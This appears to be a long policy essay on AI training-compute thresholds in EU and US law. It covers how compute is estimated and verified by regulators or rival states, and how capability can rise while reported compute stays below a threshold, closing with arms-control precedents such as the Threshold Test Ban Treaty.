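Developers must report their best estimate, not the lowest figure within the margin, and the legal presumption depends on the compute they actually used. But a regulator would struggle to show that an estimate of 8.2 × 10²⁴ was deliberately low rather than mistaken.

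A developer should be able to estimate, with an error well below 30 percent, the compute used in pre-training it has already finished. It knows the exact number of parameters, has records of how many tokens it processed, and can work out the operations per token from the design. Larger errors are likely for work that hasn't happened yet or that another company carried out.

Developers must make their first estimate before the main training run begins, so that they can notify the Commission early. At that point the invented company may not know how much reinforcement learning it will need. Estimating from chip-hours might not help, because chips run less efficiently when a model generates text. Zhao and colleagues explain that memory speed then becomes the main constraint, so a utilisation figure from pre-training would overstate the operations in any stage spent mostly generating text. If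 the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep monitoring the compute it actually uses and notify the Commission if the total later exceeds the threshold.

The compute used to generate the synthetic data may be even harder to count. If the company bought access to somebody else's closed model, its figure of 200 billion active parameters may be only a guess. If the true number were 90 billion, the total would be just under 10²⁵. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating such items from context and market prices for compute, which is reasonable but imprecise.

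### How many models are close to a threshold

Even a large error in the estimate would leave a model trained with 10²⁶ operations far above the EU threshold of 10²⁵. With a 30 percent margin of error, it is unclear whether a model is above the threshold only if its estimate falls between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵. That range is narrow, spanning less than a factor of two, while training runs differ by factors of thousands.

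As a rough estimate, if models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶, about 13 percent of them would fall in the band. Real models are unlikely to be spread so evenly, particularly if some developers aim to finish just below the threshold. Still, if tens of models pass 10²⁵, as observers expected in April 2026, there would probably be a handful of doubtful cases.

Doubtful cases are more common around the lower European threshold of 10²³. To justify that threshold, the European Commission estimated the compute of eight unnamed models, with results from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³. A 30 percent error could move two of the eight across the threshold, and a slightly larger error could move two more. The sample overstates how common such cases are, because the Commission deliberately chose models of about the size it wanted the threshold to cover.

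At least one prominent model is very close to the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations under the design formula. That is 3 percent below the threshold without counting any post-training, and the formula's error for V3 was larger than 3 percent.

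To build V4-Pro, DeepSeek trained separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, each with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then used distillation to combine their abilities in a single model. Under the Commission's general rule, the experts' training should count because it contributed to the final model's capabilities. But the annex also exempts the training of parent models used in distillation, and the experts fit that description. The final distillation stage counts on either reading because it updates the model's parameters. The annex therefore leaves unclear which training to count for V4-Pro, and the compute estimate is also too rough to show which side of the threshold the model is on.

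In Europe, miscounting the compute of a model near the threshold has limited consequences. When a developer contests the presumption of systemic risk, the Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a total of 1.06 × 10²⁵ is weaker evidence of systemic risk than 10²⁶. California's SB 53 makes no such distinction, so a 2 percent difference, which neither formula can reliably detect, could decide whether the law covers a model.

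## Who can confirm a developer's figure

Anyone can repeat the calculations for DeepSeek's models, because the company published their parameter and token counts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep these numbers secret for their leading models. If one of them reported 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold, a regulator would need other evidence to check the figure.

### Logs, audits and bills

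The developer has the best evidence. Its training software logs how many tokens it has processed, and its engineers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. An outsider could use these records and the model's design to recalculate the operations in a finished pre-training run fairly closely. But accurate logs of one run don't show whether the company left out another run, or whether it generated private synthetic data that the European guidelines count.

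An auditor can look for such gaps by comparing the logs with records the company keeps for other purposes, such as the schedule of jobs on its computers. This works only if the auditor can choose which records to see. Even under Illinois's audit rule, a company whose undercounted total fell below 10²⁶ would not have to hire an auditor.

A cloud company's records are harder for the developer to alter. They show how many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how long, but not how efficiently the chips ran. For DeepSeek-V3, this uncertainty alone gave a range from 2.8 × 10²⁴ to 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The records also don't show which model the customer was training, or whether it was training one at all. A developer that uses its own data centres, as Google does, has no cloud company whose records a regulator could compare with the developer's.

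### Counting chips and measuring power

A list of the developer's chips sets an upper bound on its compute. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed for 90 days could perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If an inspector knew only that utilisation was between 30 and 50 percent, the total could be from 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 3.9 × 10²⁵. The difference between those totals is large enough to hide the training of another model above the EU threshold.

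Chip counts are more useful for a rule about speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set numerical thresholds. Two of those would prohibit both training runs above 10²⁷ operations and processing speeds above 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations per second. About ten thousand H100s would reach the lower speed limit, so an inspector could check it by counting chips, without finding out what they had done.

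A power meter outside the developer's control is another possible source of evidence, since every operation uses energy. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings. In experiments on Nvidia's A100 chips, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings constrain the total number of operations only weakly on their own, but much more tightly if the verifier can also rerun the declared work.

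A meter is better at showing that training is taking place. Chips that train a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the data centre's power draw rises and falls regularly. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96 percent of undisguised simulated training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. With the most effective disguise they tried, up to 13 percent of runs went undetected over a full day's observation. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with this disguise also took roughly two to four times as much compute.

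They had no measurements from a real data centre, and other workloads with a similar rhythm also set off the detector. An alarm would give an inspector a reason to ask questions, but no number to compare with a threshold.

### What outsiders can estimate

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, tries to supply the figures that companies don't report. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes training compute as one of the most important items in the database and often difficult to estimate. When a company has published enough about a model's design or hardware, researchers can use the formulas described earlier. For closed models, they have to rely on weaker clues, such as the cost of a similar model. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the database has since 2024 defined its confidence grades by 90 percent confidence intervals, ranges that should contain the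 true value nine times in ten.

Such estimates can support a comparison even when the exact figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5 very likely took more training compute than GPT-5, although the newer model was better at many useful tasks. It attributes this to new post-training methods that let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pre-training. The $200 million is a loose figure for GPT-4.5. In a footnote, Epoch expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than xAI's Grok 4, which it puts at around $500 million.

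The comparison covers only each model's final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, because OpenAI's estimated spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also asks whether a small model's total should include the training of a larger model that generated its data. An outsider could therefore estimate the final run's compute correctly and still not have the number a particular law requires.

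Epoch AI does not appear to have published estimates of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026. More is known about the total compute of whole companies, though the evidence is still thin. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over time in electrical power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Its capacity reached about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch converts to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. One million H100s could support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, so the company's total is little help in estimating the compute used for any single model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* acknowledges that it has no great estimate of total compute for each of the five developers with the most resources.

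### What the European Commission can demand

A regulator with legal powers can ask the developer directly, but in May 2026 the European Commission still depended on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered access to a new model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to its Mythos model.

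The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that, under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require providers to produce documents and any further information needed to show that they comply. Annex XI of the Act requires providers to document the computing used for training. The Commission can fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments for these evaluations, and that in extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

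An evaluation would not reveal how many operations went into training a model, because nobody can work that out from the model's answers. But it could show that a model below the threshold has high-impact capabilities, which would give the Commission grounds to designate it anyway.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, but Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date fits better with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

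It is less clear whether companies had to reply. Mondaq describes requests for information as legally binding, but the AI Office titled these "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, although the AI Office can fine it for a misleading answer.

One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties. None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that a request alone does not establish a breach.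 The Commission can demand evidence for a compute figure, but there is no public sign that it has tested one.

### Checking a run by repeating part of it

A rival government cannot fine a developer for submitting false documents. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes testing the developer's account against traces that the training leaves on the chips. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) The scheme works as follows:

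1. Governments keep a directory of who owns each specialised AI chip, starting from the small number of factories that can make them.
2. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, built-in software briefly pauses a chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It also records a hash of the copy, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the copy.
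3. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the training data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints. It gives the verifier hashes of the transcript, so it cannot rewrite the transcript later.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory, look for signs of tampering and collect the recorded hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript that explains how training led to those weights.
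6. On a set of computers that both sides trust, the verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats a short stretch of the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

Small hardware differences affect the calculation, so the results will not match exactly and the verifier allows a small margin. If several stretches match closely enough, the verifier accepts the transcript and can calculate the run's total compute from it. This avoids repeating the whole run, which would take as much compute as the original. The trusted computers have no outside connection, so the developer can prove its figure without handing over its data or weights.

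Random sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. A run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations would occupy 314 H100s for a year. A total of 771 random inspections a year would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one chip with evidence of the run if the developer owned 100,000 chips. Sixty inspections would be enough for a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, because the developer would have to use many more of its chips. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could detect runs of 10²⁵ operations worldwide. That is somewhat fewer inspectors than the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

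The calculation is less helpful for runs just above a threshold. A copy of the weights from before the threshold doesn't prove that the run crossed it, since the developer might have stopped training there. Shavit therefore calculates the chance of catching runs of at least twice the threshold, though a verifier could compensate by looking for smaller runs. Even a genuine transcript would contain only the synthetic text used in training and not necessarily the discarded samples, while the European Commission's annex also counts the compute used to generate those samples.

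The main unsolved problem is forgery. Researchers had already found ways to fake transcripts that passed an earlier version of the test, and Shavit leaves it to others to find a method that is both efficient and provably secure. A determined government might spend more compute on a forgery than on the original run. The verifier has the advantage that it can keep some of its tests secret until the developer has committed to a transcript. Many older chips also lack the hardware needed to make the logs trustworthy.

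### Designs and experiments since 2023

Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the options, drawing on 18 expert interviews. These include features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. Some of the chip features are already common because they protect companies against theft. But Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could evade both the built-in features and the external devices.

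They think whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could start with relatively little preparation. How well these would work depends on how many employees know about a violation and whether they stay loyal or lie convincingly. An employee might know that a company had hidden a training run without knowing whether it took 9 × 10²⁴ operations or 2 × 10²⁵.

The more recent *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device that would record hashes of all data entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later select some of the hashes and require the operator to produce the matching data and show that its declared work accounts for that data. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of revealing it.

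The device would make it harder to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but would not directly stop the training. It is still only a specification, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. Nobody appears to have built a complete version of Shavit's system either.

### A regulator and a rival state

A verifier has to check that the developer has described its declared training correctly and that it has not trained anything else. Baker and colleagues divide the second task into accounting for all the work in known data centres and checking that there are no hidden ones. A domestic regulator has an advantage because a company's employees, suppliers and tax records are within reach of the law. A company also usually wants to sell its model, which makes the model's existence hard to hide.

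| Evidence | Domestic regulator | Rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs | Can often order the company to produce them | Sees what the other side agrees to show |
| Cloud and electricity bills | Can often obtain them by law | Needs the other state's consent, or spies |
| Employees | Can question them and protect whistleblowers | Has to reach people whose government may silence them |
| Number of chips | Can compare sales records with the company's list | Estimates production, imports and smuggling |
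| Partial rerun of training | Could make it a legal requirement | Needs computers that both sides trust |

Undeclared chips are the biggest difficulty for a rival state. An April 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that between 290,000 and about 1.6 million AI chips had been smuggled to China. Ten thousand of them, if they were H100s running at 40 percent of full speed, could perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month. Ten thousand chips is less than 4 percent of the lower estimate, so a verifier could overlook enough chips for a very large training run. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose wouldn't help, because nobody would install it in a data centre that inspectors didn't know about.

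A government could also spread one training run across several companies, so that each used only a small share of its chips. Shavit proposes sampling all the chips in the world as if they had a single owner, but this requires many more inspections and a complete directory. Intelligence agencies might find a hidden data centre through its construction, its power supply or a worker. They would have more trouble proving how many operations its chips had performed, or persuading other states without revealing their sources.

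A domestic regulator can check a compute figure today roughly as it would a company's accounts, by demanding the records, comparing them with those of other companies and punishing false statements. This should be enough to expose a model declared at a tenth of its true compute, but not to settle a dispute over a few percent. A rival state can repeat the arithmetic if the developer has published the model's design, but it has to trust the published inputs. It also has no reliable way at present to confirm that the other side has not trained a larger model in secret.

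## How capability can rise while compute stays below the threshold

A developer can accurately report a figure below 10²⁵ operations and still have a model as capable as some above that threshold. It may have arranged its work to keep the count low, or used better methods than earlier developers had and so needed less compute for the same capability. Legislators can respond to deliberate avoidance with rules on which operations count towards the total. Those rules do little when methods improve, because the developer has left no operations out of its count.

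### Keeping the count low on purpose

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler consider compute hard to circumvent. With a given design and training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker and usually less dangerous model. Most of the workarounds that lawyers and researchers discuss avoid this loss of capability by drawing on compute that someone has already used for another model.

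Distillation is the best-known method. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a developer that trains a large "teacher" model and uses it to train a smaller "student". The student is nearly as capable but takes fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute.

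The European Commission's guidelines do not count the teacher's own training toward a distilled model's compute. But Fenwick points to Article 51(1)(a) of the AI Act, which allows officials to classify a model by its results on benchmarks and other technical indicators, whatever its compute. The American state laws have no comparable fallback, and New York dropped its clause on distilled models.

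A company can also start from another firm's published weights. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The European guidelines make the modifying company responsible for the result if it uses more than a third of the original compute, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. California's law adds later fine-tuning to the original total, which at least stops a developer from treating each new version as a new model with its own compute count.

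A project can also consist of several models. The computer scientist Sara Hooker observes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that many products pass a request through a series of models that may not be powerful individually. She found no guidance on whether a threshold applied to each model or to the whole system. The Commission's later rule on averaged weights answers part of the question, but it doesn't naturally extend to separate models that only exchange outputs.

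A threshold's wording can also leave a gap. President Biden's executive order set a lower threshold for biological models, but Hooker pointed out that a developer could avoid it by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Her example is Galactica, which could work with biological sequences but probably would not fall under the lower threshold because most of its training data was other material.

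Policy papers raise these possibilities, but none is a documented case of a developer keeping a model below a compute threshold to escape a legal duty. Compute figures alone would rarely prove such a motive. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training compute is just below the European threshold, but a company might stop there because of its budget or chip supply.

### A chip designed to fit under a limit

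Nvidia has designed a product to meet a regulatory threshold, though the threshold applied to chips rather than models. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips that exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 transferred data at exactly 600. By early November, Chinese companies were advertising a new Nvidia chip, the A800, with a rate of 400, as Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*. The other main specifications were the same or almost unchanged, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*.

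Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program the chip to exceed the limit. A buyer or an official could compare the published speed with the rule, so the limit worked as intended in that nobody had to argue about whether the chip complied. An analyst told Reuters that the slower links were a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together, but they did not prevent large training runs. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a later chip that Nvidia also made for China with links below the limit.

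In October 2023 the Biden administration moved to stop these sales, as Fortune (2023) reported. The Commerce Department dropped link speed as a criterion and instead judged chips by their total processing performance and their performance density, which is performance relative to chip area. A manufacturer could no longer comply just by slowing a chip's links. The correction took a year, during which Nvidia could lawfully sell the chips.

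Nvidia could reduce link speed, the regulated quantity, and keep most of what its customers wanted. If Heim and Koessler are right, a model developer would find this harder, because a model's usefulness depends more on training compute than a chip's does on link speed. But their argument depends on the training method staying fixed, and methods improve every year.

### How quickly the same capability gets cheaper

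Suppose that developers need g times less training compute each year to reach a given capability. If that capability takes C operations today, then after t years it takes:

compute needed = C / gᵗ

For a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today, three years of progress at g = 3 reduce the requirement to 3.7 × 10²³. At g = 6 it falls to 4.6 × 10²², which is below the 10²³ that the European Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Doubling g makes the requirement after three years eight times smaller, and researchers disagree about the value of g.

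Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, F:

capability = k × ln F + b

The value of k shows how much extra compute helps, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute, and this factor is g. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which Meta had trained by a single recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year:

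g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Their range for g is 1 to 50. At 1 the requirement would not fall, while at 50 it would fall from 10²⁵ to 8 × 10¹⁹ operations in three years. Most of this uncertainty comes from k. The Llama 2 family alone implies that g is about 4, and the Llama 3.1 family implies about 20. Ho and colleagues can't explain the difference. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, they estimated g at about 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

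MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives higher figures. It measures how quickly later developers match a capability that a leading model already has, which is what matters for a threshold. For each level of capability, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The median of these lines gives a g of 16, and an average using the author's subjective weights gives 60. The author expected about 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

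The benchmark paper's lead author, Anson Ho, later gave his own best guess of 10, which includes post-training, in Epoch AI's newsletter. The lowest estimate here, 3, comes from a 2024 study he led on pre-training between 2012 and 2023.

| Estimate | g | Range | Compute needed after three years, from 10²⁵ | Time until a 10²⁶ capability needs only 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | 3 | | 3.7 × 10²³ | 25 months |
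| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1–50 | 4.6 × 10²² | 15 months |
| Ho's best guess | 10 | 2–50 | 10²² | 12 months |
| MIRI, expected for the next year | 20 | 2–200 | 1.25 × 10²¹ | 9 months |

Ho distrusts fitting lines because each line rests on just a few models and some have implied 30,000-fold gains a year. One of his own papers assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls clearly false, and a critic calculated that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Developers may also tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

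Treating g as constant is also a problem. In an experiment that Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, but 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Epoch AI also suggests that some advances help only in large runs. If so, the formula may exaggerate how far the requirement can fall, because some of the gains would disappear in smaller runs. However, the experiment stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so it is weak evidence about models trained with close to 10²⁵.

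Even if the middle estimates are right, a limit like the one in MIRI's draft treaty would be hard to maintain. If methods kept improving at g = 10, a capability that required 10²⁴ operations, the treaty's limit, would require only 10²², its monitoring threshold, two years later. After that, developers could reach it in training runs too small to be monitored. The treaty's members would have to keep lowering both numbers or find a way to slow the research.

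### Capability added after the main run

Some of the improvement comes from post-training, which can improve a model substantially with few operations. Davidson and colleagues (2023), whom Heim and Koessler cite, found that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Counting post-training operations toward the total therefore captures very little of the improvement. If fine-tuning adds 1 percent to the operations of a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴, the total rises to about 9.1 × 10²⁴, but the model might perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations or more.

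Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run. They wrote that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and that the highest share they knew of was about 14 percent, apart from one small robotics model. Companies also fine-tune the same model many times, so somebody would have to keep recalculating the total. European and Californian officials do count post-training. Counting it makes the total more complete, and will matter more if developers spend a larger share of their compute on reinforcement learning, but it doesn't make the total a much better guide to capability.

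Inference compute, the operations performed when somebody runs a finished model, does not count toward the training total. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers so that software can pick the best. Both require more passes through the same weights. Requesting a hundred attempts at a problem uses roughly a hundred times as much inference compute as requesting one, but the developer's declared figure stays the same. Hooker adds that users can improve some models' answers without further training by giving them whole books to work from or connecting them to a search system.

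Some of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models score higher than GPT-4.5 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, more than six times the European threshold, and judges that o4-mini probably took fewer than 10²⁵. Yet o4-mini scores 2.47 when set to reason at length, while GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. The best models were improving by about 0.55 a year on this scale, so the gap equals roughly eight months of progress. Two earlier small models, o1-mini and o3-mini, also score higher than GPT-4.5.

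The comparison has weaknesses. Epoch AI inferred o4-mini's position relative to the threshold from the model's small size, because OpenAI has not published the figures needed to calculate it. The benchmarks probably give extra weight to mathematics and reasoning, which favors models that reason at length. The comparison also does not separate the effect of inference from that of training the model to reason. However, these weaknesses are unlikely to fully explain why three models that are probably below the threshold outperform one well above it.

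Inference compute complicates capability tests as well as compute counts. An evaluator who lets a model reason only briefly may conclude that it lacks an ability it would show if a customer let it reason for longer. If the European Commission wants to designate a model below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for its capabilities, it will have to decide how much inference compute to allow in the test.

### Hooker's critique and the first-filter reply

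Hooker concluded that compute thresholds, as governments were using them in 2024, were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, she headed the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer that such rules could affect. Cohere based its policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds* on her work.

Her main evidence is that small models were improving fast. On a public leaderboard, the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters went from an average score of about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Meta's Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, an older model with 180 billion. These comparisons are indirect evidence about compute because they use parameter counts, and a small model trained on a lot of text can take more compute than its size suggests. But the drift estimates, which use training compute, mostly support her argument.

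She also argues that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. To justify its choice, a government would need to know at what scale dangerous abilities appear, which researchers have a poor record of predicting. Code models also typically need less compute than general language models, while models that serve many languages need more, so a single threshold may burden a harmless translation model and miss a more worrying code model.

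Responding to Hooker, Heim and Koessler accept that better methods weaken compute as a proxy for capability, but they expect this to happen gradually. They think she overlooks that a threshold should serve only as a first filter. Errors at that stage do less harm if a second check follows.

This reply works better for Europe, where the Commission can still designate a capable model below the threshold, than for the American states, whose laws have no such provision. Hooker's objection applies almost fully to the state laws, at least regarding which models they fail to cover.

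Another defence of thresholds is that new dangers should appear first in the largest models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, argues that the most advanced language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute". That is less certain now, since GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. If the pattern broadly holds, a threshold would still give regulators early warning of a new ability. At g = 6, they would have about fifteen months before other developers could reach the same ability with a tenth of the compute. The value of the warning depends on whether regulators can do anything useful in that time.

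### More models above the line every year

As developers train with more compute, more and more unremarkable models exceed a fixed threshold, even though better methods let capable ones stay below it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed such thresholds. They projected the world's total compute for AI, estimated the share that developers would use to train released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

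| Year | Above 10²⁵ by year's end | Above 10²⁶ by year's end | New that year and within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The forecast fits the counts from its first months. Epoch AI listed 33 models at or above 10²⁵ operations in mid-2025, close to the midpoint between Kumar and Manning's figures of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. Epoch AI could not tell whether another 22 models reached the threshold, so the true number could have been much higher. The list is too old to test the forecast of 77 for the end of 2026. For the American threshold, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by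 the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. Kumar and Manning's forecast of 24 is close to this, though both forecasts draw on the same database.

Neither forecast gives the number of models a regulator will have to deal with. Some developers release their models only in China, where European law would not apply, which would lower the number. But Epoch AI counts a model and its post-trained versions as one, and a law might treat some of those versions separately, which would raise it. The workload will grow either way, and Kumar and Manning warn that it could strain regulators and burden developers whose models no longer stand out.

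They consider a threshold that moves with the largest model, for instance by covering every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. The last column of the table shows that the number of newly covered models would then stay at about 15 a year. Hooker proposes a similar threshold that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, though she would base it on several measures. The drawback is that the threshold rises as the largest model grows. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was trained with 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which would have set the threshold at 4.6 × 10²⁵. A new model with as much training compute as GPT-4o, an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, would then have fallen below the threshold without being any safer.

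A relative threshold would also be harder to check. A developer can compare its own records with a fixed threshold of 10²⁵, but to apply a relative one it would need to know how much compute the largest model took, and leading companies generally keep that secret. In Kumar and Manning's example, the regulator uses the largest model at the start of each three-month period as the reference. The regulator would need a reliable figure for that model, because an error would change the threshold for every other developer.

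## How numerical limits fared in earlier arms control

Rival governments have been bound by numerical limits before, even though no court had authority over them and much of the evidence was secret. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the Iran nuclear deal each set a value that a state could not exceed. The INF Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions instead use numbers to define which weapons they ban.

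| Agreement | Number | What somebody had to measure | Main dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | 150 kilotons | Energy of an underground explosion | Whether Soviet tests exceeded the limit | In force since 1990, after joint measurements |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 500 to 5,500 km | How far a missile can fly | The range of one Russian missile | Lapsed in August 2019 |
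| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | 300 kg | Mass of enriched uranium | Which material counted | Iran openly passed the limit in July 2019 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Fewer than ten submunitions, each over 4 kg | Contents of a munition | Which weapons to exempt | In force since 2010, without the largest military powers |

### Measuring 150 kilotons from abroad

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The delegations wrote the treaty in five weeks but left the number to their leaders. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American team, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the State Department wanted a lower figure and the Defense Department a higher one. Timerbaev (2007), on the Soviet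 side, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* that he expected 100, 200 or 300 kilotons. The limit constrained testing, since the Soviet Union reportedly conducted at least 24 larger tests between 1972 and 1976.

The negotiators also had to deal with nuclear explosions for digging canals or putting out oil-well fires, which could disguise weapon tests. A companion treaty of 1976 counted any explosion inside a declared test site as a weapon test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful, with the same 150-kiloton cap on each. This avoided the need to establish an explosion's purpose, a question that a "designed to" test for autonomous weapons would raise.

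Measuring the yield was much harder. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, explains the method. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, as an earthquake does, and stations thousands of kilometres away record them. For P waves, which arrive first, seismologists calculate a magnitude:

magnitude = log₁₀(A / T) + distance correction

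Here A is the size of the wave in nanometres and T is the length of one cycle in seconds. They then work back from the magnitude to the yield, Y, in kilotons:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀ Y + bias correction

The constants a and b came from American and French explosions of known yield. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. The Office also gives a formula for another type of wave, the Lg wave, at the Nevada test site. It puts a 150-kiloton test at magnitude 6.00 and a 300-kiloton test at 6.22. By comparison, P-wave readings from individual stations typically scatter by 0.3 to 0.4 before corrections, so seismologists average many of them.

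The bias correction was the most contentious term. The deep rock under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. The same bomb would therefore register about 0.35 magnitude units higher in Kazakhstan. Even if magnitude rose by one unit for every tenfold increase in yield, leaving out the correction would make a 150-kiloton test look like a 336-kiloton one. American officials increased their correction several times as evidence accumulated. British seismologists had allowed for the geology better and produced lower estimates, which Ifft says eventually won acceptance.

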